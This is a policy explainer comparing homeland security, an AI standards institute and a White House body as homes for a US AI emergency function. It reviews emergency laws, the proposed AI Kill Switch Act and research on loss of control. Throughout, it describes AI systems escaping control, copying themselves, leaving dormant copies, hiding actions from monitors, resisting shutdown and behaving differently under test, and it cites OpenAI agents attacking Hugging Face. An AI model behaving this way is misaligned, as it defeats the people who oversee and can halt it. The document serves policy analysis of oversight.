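# Where to place a national AI emergency function: homeland security, an AI institute or an interagency body

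## What an AI emergency function is and why its location is disputed

An AI emergency function is the part of a government that learns of a dangerous event involving an advanced AI system, judges how serious it is, decides what to do and directs the response. It includes the people who do this work, their legal powers and their procedures. Governments have long had such functions for epidemics, nuclear accidents and attacks on computer networks. For AI, the United States has only pieces of one, scattered across several departments, and in 2026 members of Congress and the White House gave different answers about who should coordinate them.

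Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning to describe what such a function might need. They considered what the federal government would notice and could do in three cases: an AI system escapes its developer's control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, or a user gets a public model to help with a biological weapon. Their summary of recommendations includes a dedicated unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency. The unit as described would have no power to give orders, and they did not specify in the summary where in government to place it. For the related task of interviewing staff at AI companies, they suggested, as examples, the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure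 Security Agency (CISA) in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The current dispute is over roughly the same choice, with the White House as a third option.

### What the function covers

Regulating AI in normal times differs from handling an AI emergency, though the same officials may do both. A regulator sets standing rules on which tests a company runs before it releases a model, what records it keeps and who audits it. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires several agencies to design a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. This is routine oversight, and it is light because the order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing. An emergency function takes over when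 a model is already out of control, in the wrong hands or doing damage, and someone has only hours to decide what to do.

Shutting down a model involves both activities. An official can order a company to shut a model down only if the company has kept the means to do it, and keeping the means is a duty that applies in normal times. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would create both this standing duty and the emergency power, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

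In an AI emergency, an AI system is the source of the danger or the means of causing it. This differs from using AI as a tool in disaster relief, as when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs aerial photographs through an image model to find houses damaged by a hurricane. FEMA could still have a role in an AI emergency, because people need help when a hospital network goes down, whatever the cause. Emergency planners call this work consequence management, which means dealing with an event's effects on people, services and infrastructure rather than stopping its cause.

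### Frontier AI and the ways it can go wrong

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. Anthropic's model Mythos is one example of frontier AI. Its ability to carry out cyberattacks prompted a White House response in spring 2026, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

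Which AI systems count as frontier is partly a legal choice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their cyber abilities. These tests won't always cover the same systems. A cheaply built model with strong hacking abilities could meet the NSA's threshold but not the bill's, while an expensive model with dangerous biology capabilities but weak hacking abilities would meet only the bill's.

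Loss of control usually means that an AI system acts outside what its developer or user authorised and nobody can readily stop it. One example would be a model that hacks its way out of a company's research network and copies itself to a remote data centre. Policymakers in Washington got a real example to consider in July 2026, when OpenAI's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lieu and Moran unveiled their bill days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill defines loss of control more broadly, counting any case outside structured testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A model that rewrote one of its safety restrictions in pursuit of such a goal would qualify even if an engineer switched it off a minute later.

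Misuse means that a person uses a working system for harmful purposes, for example by bypassing a public model's safeguards to get help with a biological weapon. Malfunction means that a system fails at its job without anyone intending harm and without the system pursuing some other goal. For example, software that balances the load on a power grid might misread a sensor and black out a city.

Each kind of AI emergency tends to bring in a different agency. Misuse looks like a crime or a foreign attack, a grid failure looks like a matter for energy officials, and loss of control calls for people who understand the model. In the first hours, nobody may know which kind they are dealing with. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) describes a run of failures in November 2026 that included a nationwide halt to flights, a global Microsoft Outlook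 outage and disruptions to the NSA's classified communications. Officials insisted that they had no sign of a coordinated cyberattack. The Wall Street Journal traced a string of outages at banks, airlines, tech companies and federal agencies to software patches meant to fix flaws that AI had found. If that account is right, the outages fit none of the usual categories, because AI contributed to them but no model escaped, no one misused one, and the AI may have done its job correctly. Democrats in Congress still complained that the administration had been slow to explain what was happening.

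### The candidate homes and the agencies around them

One argument for DHS is that it already contains one agency that defends civilian networks and another that runs disaster relief. The Commerce Department has an AI institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose technical staff test frontier AI. A White House office or an interagency body (a group drawn from several agencies) would start with the president's authority and a view across departments, but would have to borrow most of its technical staff.

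Two name changes affect searches for these bodies in federal documents. Since 29 September 2026 the executive branch has used "Super Intelligence", or "SI", for AI, under an order that appears in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, and existing regulations keep their wording. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which could affect the Lieu–Moran bill because it takes its definition of AI from the same statute. The executive branch also calls the Defense Department the Department of War.

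| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Handles domestic security, from borders to disasters; contains CISA and FEMA |
| CISA | Protects civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure protect theirs |
| FEMA | Coordinates federal disaster relief |
| Commerce Department | Handles trade, export controls and technical standards |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Develops measurement methods and technical standards within Commerce; contains CAISI |
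| CAISI | Tests frontier AI models and works with their developers |
| National Security Council | Advises the president on foreign and defence matters and coordinates the departments |
| Homeland Security Council | Does the same for threats inside the country |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates digital policy across government |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal AI efforts for the president |
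| Defense Department | Runs the armed forces; contains the NSA and Cyber Command |
| NSA | Gathers intelligence from foreign communications and helps secure national security networks |
| Cyber Command | Conducts military operations in cyberspace |
| Energy Department | Runs the national laboratories and maintains the nuclear stockpile |
| Director of National Intelligence | Heads the intelligence agencies as a group and advises the president |
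| Justice Department | Prosecutes federal crimes; contains the FBI |
| FBI | Investigates computer crime, terrorism and espionage inside the country |
| Treasury Department | Watches over the financial system; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws under the June 2026 order |
| Federal Trade Commission | Enforces consumer protection and competition law |

### Timeline to December 2026

- **November 2023:** The Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute.
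- **June 2025:** Commerce renames the institute CAISI.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which divides AI cybersecurity tasks among several agencies.
- **23 July 2026:** Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives; it would give DHS a shutdown power.
- **4 October 2026:** Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.
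- **5 November 2026:** The Justice Department announces a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own.
- **25 November 2026:** The White House announces a reorganisation of its cyber teams.
- **3 December 2026:** Members of the administration's AI task force meet companies that signed its voluntary AI accord.

The entries from October onward describe a structure that is still changing. Clayton's task force answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The similarly named unit at the Justice Department has the narrower job of keeping foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That job mostly concerns misuse and has little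 bearing on loss of control.

Clayton took on another role in late November. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, left, and early reports said Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would become acting director. Three days after Matishak's report, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would run the office while Davies sought Senate confirmation. Two days later, the White House said it would put its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, according to MeriTalk. The National Cyber Director's office is also to join the new structure, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, but the announcement gave no completion date. So at the end of 2026, the White House option involves a structure that is still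 being set up.

The December meeting did little to settle who handles an emergency. The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) cover outside auditors, board committees and internal controls, with deadlines at the end of December and the end of January. These are mostly duties for normal times, and none of the milestones establishes which official a company should call when a model escapes its control.

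### Why the location matters

Where a government places its AI emergency function has consequences that good staff can't easily undo. Still, much of what Wasil and colleagues recommend, such as a hotline with trained staff, regular drills and government auditors inside AI companies, could work under more than one department.

The function's location affects who hears about an emergency first and whom people are willing to tell. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, a few worried employees could warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. A published phone number would help, but callers will also consider what whoever answers might do to them. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and it mentions the use of AI agents. A company whose agent has got into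 a stranger's network may well speak to its lawyers before anyone close to the prosecutors. It would probably talk more freely to an institute that already tests its models, but the institute would then have to pass the news on to whoever can act, which takes time.

The function's location also affects whether the team running a response can give orders. A White House announcement can create a task force, but it can't by itself create a new legal power to compel a private company. Congress can create one, and it usually names the official who holds it. The Lieu–Moran bill names the DHS secretary. If it passed while the emergency function sat elsewhere, one team would run the response and another would have to sign the shutdown order. The dispute over location therefore overlaps with an older one about regulation, because someone who dislikes shutdown orders has a reason to prefer a location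 that cannot issue them, whatever its other merits. The Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross clashed at times with colleagues and tech industry officials over how to increase oversight of leading AI models without burdensome rules.

Location also determines whose staff judge the evidence. Suppose a developer reports that a model has been hiding its actions from a monitoring system. Intelligence analysts might look for foreign involvement, network defenders for an intrusion, and model testers for a flaw in training. All of them may be partly right, but one group's interpretation has to prevail. The June order and the bill both give model testers an advisory role at most. Under the order, the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST's director has only a consulting role in setting up that process, and the order does not mention CAISI. Under the bill,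 DHS would consult Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine whether an incident had occurred.

Finally, the function's location affects how Congress can oversee it. The homeland security committees oversee DHS, the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee oversee NIST, and the intelligence committees oversee the intelligence agencies. White House staff are harder for Congress to oversee because presidents of both parties have resisted letting their close advisers testify. This matters more now because Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027. In November, senators were able to question Trump's nominee to lead CISA about proposed cuts to its budget and staff because the post requires Senate confirmation. The Senate had confirmed Clayton as Director of National Intelligence, but it had no vote on making him chair of the Super Intelligence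 Force.

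## List the jobs to be done and the legal powers each one needs

An AI emergency function has seven main jobs: receiving reports, assessing them technically, declaring an emergency, ordering containment, managing the consequences, informing the public and investigating afterwards. One agency doesn't have to do all of them. FEMA can shelter people after a blackout and CAISI's testers can tell whether a model has copied itself, but neither can do the other's job. Before comparing agencies that could host the function, it helps to know what each job requires and which laws already support it.

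### How researchers arrived at these jobs

Wasil and colleagues wrote a plausible story for each of their three imagined scenarios, then looked for points where the government would miss the warning, fail to pass it to senior officials or fail to act. They found weaknesses at every stage. Companies at the time had to share the results of formal safety tests, but an engineer who noticed an alarming ability in some other way had no duty to report it. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why a model that speeds up AI research is a security matter.

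In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, the government needs to do three things within 48 hours: halt development of the system, secure its weights and gather AI and security experts. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can copy and run it. If the weights are stolen or published, nobody can recall the copies, and a shutdown order aimed at the original developer would do little. For those cases, Wasil and colleagues put most of the effort into prevention.

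The emergency unit they proposed could also write response plans and clarify which agency does what. They suggested the White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy as inspiration, but didn't argue for placing the unit in the White House. They also suggested that reports could arrive through hotlines that CISA, DHS and the FBI already run, with added staff trained in AI. Stories like these are useful for exposing missing steps, but they don't show how likely each failure is or whether the unit would have prevented it.

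In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They drew on research into warning signs, such as deception and autonomous replication, and on AI companies' published safety frameworks. They recommended that developers rehearse their escalation procedures and that governments consider mandatory reporting. Their summary calls for better coordination among developers, AI institutes and government departments, but names no lead agency. Without an agreed trigger, each agency can reasonably decide that an event isn't yet its responsibility.

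Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, offered a possible threshold. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then distinguished three degrees:

- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain.
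- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. They started with a 2011 risk assessment led by DHS, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and then adjusted that figure for inflation. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were classified as bounded, four as strict and none as deviation.

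This threshold could help planners decide which events deserve a national response, but it would make a poor trigger because nobody knows the total cost in the first hour. The figure is also debatable. The same 2011 assessment set the bar at $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so an AI system that blacked out a city could count as a national event at a tenth of the cost. Because Stix and colleagues used one damage estimate for both severity and persistence, their chart can't separate a costly incident that ends quickly from a less costly one that nobody can stop, which would worry an emergency manager a lot. Their executive summary calls for "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans" but doesn't assign the plans to an agency.

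### What each job takes

Receiving reports requires staff who can tell, at any hour and within minutes of a call, whether the caller is describing an odd test result or a model that has begun copying itself. Most callers will have no security clearance, so the first conversation has to be unclassified, but the duty officer needs a clearance to check the story against intelligence. The job also needs laws that require companies to report, let the office demand more detail and protect employees who call on their own. That protection is weak at present. In a statement that Wasil and colleagues quote, former OpenAI and DeepMind employees complained that whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many AI risks involve nothing illegal. The office should also accept reports of small incidents, because Stix and colleagues think some deviations may be early signs of something worse.

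AI companies may eventually get an information sharing and analysis center, a body through which companies in a field exchange warnings with each other and the government. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the center and gave the task jointly to DHS, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that agencies were circulating a draft memo and that the center had no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

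The technical assessment has to establish what a model did, whether it is still doing it and whether it could do worse. It needs model testers and network investigators, plus biologists if someone has used the model to work on a pathogen. They have hours at most to give a first answer, and they need high security clearances if they suspect foreign theft. The essential legal power is access to the model, its activity logs and the developer's engineers. Wasil and colleagues noted that developers' sharing of models with the AI institutes was entirely voluntary, so the testers might not get the systems that companies use internally. Even with access, the test results could mislead them, because a model may behave differently under test, as Somani and colleagues warn.

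Declaring an emergency is a political judgement more than a technical one. Whoever makes it must weigh an uncertain assessment against the harm of disrupting a large company or a public service. They may have only an hour to decide, and they need access to the most sensitive intelligence. The law should specify who can declare an emergency, what evidence they need, which powers the declaration triggers and when those powers end. RAND has run exercises on AI crises that simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. The committee is a realistic setting for the biggest decisions, but it would be slow to respond to a model spreading between servers in the middle of the night.

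Whoever orders containment must know what to switch off and what else will stop working. The order may have to target someone other than the developer. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists the infrastructure that an advanced AI system needs to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. For accidents, such as a group of AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that engineers install in advance, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For a system that deliberately resists control, he recommends planned steps of increasing severity, from isolating a few machines to shutting down networks or power.

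This difference affects the law each response needs. A circuit-breaker needs a rule, made in normal times, that requires companies to install it, so that no official has to sign an order during an emergency. Escalation needs an official who can give binding orders to cloud companies, network operators and perhaps power companies, with penalties for refusal and a quick route to a court. Those orders must be unclassified, or at least readable by an engineer without a clearance. Gruetzemacher also warns that a resisting system may leave dormant copies on other devices, so the official needs the power to keep systems off until investigators have found them. If the order is lifted too early, a remaining copy could restart the emergency.

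Managing consequences is more familiar work. It takes logistics staff, money and authority to send federal help. Most of it needs no security clearance, and it can last from hours to months. An AI emergency is unusual because containment may do much of the damage. If hospitals rely on a model to schedule operations, switching it off creates a second emergency that someone has to plan for before giving the order.

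Informing the public requires one spokesperson, a technical adviser and a fast way to declassify facts. It also requires legal authority to release information that a company has given the government, because the Trade Secrets Act, a federal criminal law, bars officials from disclosing confidential business information without such authority. The first statement should come the same day. The slow explanation of the November 2026 outages drew complaints from Congress, and there would be much more to explain about a runaway model.

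An investigation after an emergency can take months. It requires forensic skill, the power to make companies keep and hand over records, and enough independence to criticise the response. An agency that approved a model and ran the response would be judging its own decisions if it also investigated them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, is a useful model because it can subpoena evidence and doesn't regulate airlines. The law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide mistakes.

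### What existing law can compel

The Stafford Act of 1988, the main federal disaster law, gives the president powers that he or she uses mostly through FEMA. The act's definition of a "major disaster" covers natural catastrophes, as well as fires, floods and explosions from any cause, so it leaves out most AI incidents. The definition of an "emergency" is much broader and covers any occasion when the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe. President Trump made a nationwide emergency declaration for COVID-19 in March 2020, so an AI-caused failure of hospital networks would probably qualify. Normally a governor has to ask first, although the president can act alone where the federal government has primary responsibility. A declaration releases money and lets the president send other agencies to help. It can't compel an AI developer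 to do anything, so the act is useful for little beyond consequence management.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare a national emergency very quickly, but the declaration only activates powers in other statutes, and he has to name the ones he is using. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner with a joint resolution, which he can veto.

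The most relevant of the other statutes is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, provided that the threat comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the president could freeze the assets of the people involved and forbid American cloud companies to rent them computers. A foreign source would be hard to show if a model built in California escaped from a data centre there. The president's lawyers might find one once the model had copied itself abroad, but the order would then come late. IEEPA also exempts most trade in informational materials, and a developer that publishes its model's weights could argue that they qualify.

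The Defense Production Act of 1950 has come closest to compelling AI developers. The president holds the act's powers and has delegated many of them to departments, including Commerce. The act lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders, allocate materials and facilities for national defence, and demand information about an industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the act to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, security measures, who held the weights, and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order also made owners of very large computing clusters report their clusters' locations.

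Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting scheme. Wasil and colleagues pointed out that the order did not require companies to run safety tests, and that a company that reported a dangerous ability might not have had to act immediately. A president could probably revive the scheme with a new order. Using the act to shut a model down would be much harder to defend in court. Congress wrote the act to get things made, and the government's lawyers would have to argue that taking computers away from a runaway model counts as allocating them for national defence. Most of the act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

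CISA's powers come mainly from the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which Congress amended in 2018 to create the agency. They are mostly powers to help. CISA can share warnings, give advice and send a response team to a private company that asks for one, but it can't order the company to change anything. Congress later added a narrow subpoena power that lets CISA make internet providers identify the owners of vulnerable devices in critical infrastructure. A 2014 law lets the DHS secretary, acting through CISA, order civilian federal agencies to fix or disconnect their systems. In an AI emergency, CISA could use this power to make the Agriculture Department stop using a compromised model within hours. The order wouldn't bind the model's developer, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

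### Reporting and information-sharing laws

CISA should soon have a stronger legal basis for receiving reports. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents, but the duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its September 2026 target and sent the rule for White House review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The rule was still under review on 10 November, when Mascellino's (2026) *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* reported that CISA had added more technical detail to its existing form. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

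Under the 2024 proposal, which may differ from the final text, a company would have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors would have to comply. One of those sectors is information technology, so a large AI developer would probably have to comply too. If a company failed to report, CISA could ask for the information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the matter to the Justice Department.

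The proposal's definition of an incident may exclude some AI emergencies. According to National Law Review, an event must actually jeopardise an information system, or the information on it, "without lawful authority", and the effects must be substantial. Hugging Face, as the victim of OpenAI's agents, would have had a fairly clear duty to report the July attack. OpenAI's duty would have been less clear, because the law focuses on harm to the reporting company's systems rather than harm its systems do to others. A model that deceives its testers, or gives a user good advice on making a pathogen, may not involve a cyber incident. Seventy-two hours is also a long time to wait for a report if a model is still copying itself.

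Companies can share information sooner if they choose. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they give the government technical details of cyber threats, but it does not require them to do so. The act covers signs of attack, software flaws and defensive measures, so it would fit the methods an AI agent used to break into a network much better than a report that a model had started deceiving its developers. It also generally forbids the government to use the shared information for enforcement against a company's lawful activities, which makes sharing safer for companies but could make it harder for an agency to use a warning to justify an order.

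The act's protection from lawsuits generally depends on the company sending its information through a channel that DHS runs. A developer that called CAISI or a White House task force directly might not be protected. If the emergency function sat outside DHS, either the company would have to report twice or the government would have to set up a second qualifying channel. The act lets the president designate another civilian agency to run one, but not the Defense Department or the NSA. CIRCIA raises a similar but less serious problem, because the proposed rule makes an exception for companies that report to another agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. The function could therefore sit in another agency if that agency and CISA signed an agreement beforehand.

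The 2015 act is also close to expiry. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, was restored on 12 November and lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The law firm notes that companies can't easily plan around a law that keeps lapsing. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) describes a further extension to 11 December 2026. Industry groups warn that companies will share less information if the act's protection ends.

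A longer renewal has support in the House, whose defence bill would extend the act through 2035 and add a statutory definition of AI, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Government funding runs out on the same day as the act, and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported at the end of November that another stopgap looked inevitable. Congress could extend the act in the stopgap, as it did in September, but this would only postpone the deadline.

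### Matching jobs to powers

The think tank The Future Society argues that reporting an emergency is not the same as responding to it, and that no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The government has, or will soon have, several ways to learn of an emergency and one good way to help its victims, but none of these laws gives an official a clear power to make an American developer switch off its own model. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create that power. The think tank CNAS (2025) likewise found that the AI Action Plan left questions about authorities unanswered.

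| Job | Legal power it needs | Nearest existing power | Holder | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Duty to report; protection for callers | CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect; 2015 information-sharing act | CISA and DHS | Both focus on cyber threats, not dangerous model behaviour |
| Assess technically | Access to models, logs and staff | Voluntary agreements; Defense Production Act information demands | CAISI; the president, with delegation to Commerce | No tested way to compel access within hours |
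| Declare an emergency | A trigger, a named decision-maker and an end date | National Emergencies Act; Stafford Act | President | No AI trigger and few powers over developers |
| Order containment | Binding orders to developers, cloud companies and networks | IEEPA for foreign threats; directives to civilian agencies | President; DHS secretary | No clear power over a domestic developer |
| Manage consequences | Money and authority to send federal help | Stafford Act | President, through FEMA | A governor usually has to ask first |
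| Inform the public | Authority to speak and to release company information | Each agency's general powers | No single holder | Confidentiality rules and competing statements |
| Investigate afterwards | Subpoenas, record-keeping duties and independence | CIRCIA subpoenas, once the rule takes effect; criminal investigation | CISA; Justice Department | No independent investigator for AI |

The "Holder" column matters because some powers are easier to move than others. The president can generally delegate his own powers to a department head or another Senate-confirmed official, so the emergency function could use IEEPA or the Defense Production Act almost wherever it is placed. He can't simply transfer CIRCIA's powers to Commerce, because Congress gave them to CISA, which is part of DHS. A White House body could therefore start with broad powers that are poorly suited to the job, and DHS with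 narrower ones that only Congress can move.

### Eight tests for any home

- Authority: can the person in charge give a binding order to a private company, and under which statute?
- Expertise: does the body employ people who can examine a frontier model themselves, or would it have to rely on the developer's account?
- Access to developers: will companies and their employees call early, and does the body already have a secure way to see models and logs?
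- Speed: how long does it take to get from a call at night to a decision, counting every signature on the way?
- Operational reach: can the body get help to a hospital, a power company or a state government, or can it only send advice?
- Independence: can its assessors report bad news about a favoured company or a presidential policy, and does someone else investigate the response?
- Accountability: can Congress question the person who made the decision, and can a company challenge an order in court?
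- Durability: would the body keep its powers, staff and budget after a new president arrives or a law expires?

It makes more sense to ask which of a home's weaknesses another agency could cover than to score each home on every test and add up the results. Excellent testers can't make up for the lack of a containment power, and a strong containment power is dangerous if nobody can check the evidence behind its use. The tests also conflict. Companies may talk less freely to a body that can shut them down, and every extra approval that improves accountability slows the response. A department can borrow CAISI's testers for a week if the two have agreed beforehand, and FEMA can handle disaster relief whoever leads the response. A missing legal power is much harder to borrow, and Congress is unlikely to grant one in the middle of an emergency.

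## Placing the function in the homeland security department

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give DHS the containment power that existing law lacks. It would add a section to the Homeland Security Act, among the provisions that govern CISA. The section assigns most duties to "the Secretary, acting through the Director", so the homeland security secretary would hold the power and CISA's director would carry out most of those duties.

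### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the duties apply only to a company that meets three conditions. It must run an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates one. It must offer the system to others, for example through a hosted service. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year, not counting revenue from other products. A well-funded startup with a dangerous model and few paying customers would therefore be exempt, which is odd for a safety law because revenue is a poor guide to the damage a model could do.

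CISA could partly fix this by updating the definitions of covered companies and covered systems, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year. It would have to consider models' capabilities, how developers distribute the weights and the burden on small businesses. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported that CISA would also decide which incidents count, but the bill's text doesn't explicitly give it that power.

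Under the bill, companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the rule for this requirement, CISA would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the bill establishes a graduated response, but the text only requires DHS to consider one. An emergency order would still have to be proportionate to the incident.

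The secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
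- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires any damage, so DHS could act early. But it would also have a lot of discretion, because a model that hid one trivial action from a monitor would technically qualify. The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but two phone calls would probably be enough, and neither official could veto an order. The text doesn't require Commerce to test the model.

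After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify this by audit, inspection or other forensic review. The duty to preserve evidence starts only with the order, so the bill wouldn't stop a company from overwriting its logs beforehand.

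The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but with no fixed deadline. Orders would have no expiry date, so a company would depend on the secretary or the court to lift one.

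The bill's reporting requirement is its weakest part as an emergency measure. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, compared with 72 hours under the proposed CIRCIA rule. Fifteen days might be soon enough for an investigation, but DHS would have to learn of a fast-moving emergency some other way.

The fines are up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford to defy an order for a while. DHS would also have to give notice and the chance of a hearing before fining anyone. In an emergency, the secretary's power to refer the case to the Attorney General would probably be more useful, because the Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce the order.

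### Emergencies the bill could miss

Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. The bill excludes red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment, so DHS could reasonably argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to agents that have reached another company's servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the attack was exempt. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a system leaves its test environment.

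Stolen weights are a harder problem, because DHS couldn't order a data centre to switch off a rogue copy unless the centre's operator itself met the revenue test. Misuse is also an awkward fit. If a user tricked a model into helping with a pathogen, DHS might have to wait for ten deaths or argue that the model had acted against its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting.

The bill's critics doubt that a federal order would help even in the cases it covers. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says it is "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The objection about speed is a good one against the emergency order, whichever federal agency holds the power.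 It is much weaker against the standing duty to maintain a working off switch, because a company can use the switch without waiting for a federal order. The effect on competition is hard to judge before anyone has tried such a rule.

Lieu's office also cites an episode in June 2026, when the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call reported that the controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Commerce lifted the controls later that month. So the government can already force a model offline indirectly in some circumstances, in a way that neither Congress nor Anthropic had planned for.

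### Where the bill stands

On 26 November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. If that fails, the bill lapses and someone will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects should improve then, because House Democrats will hold the majority and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post.

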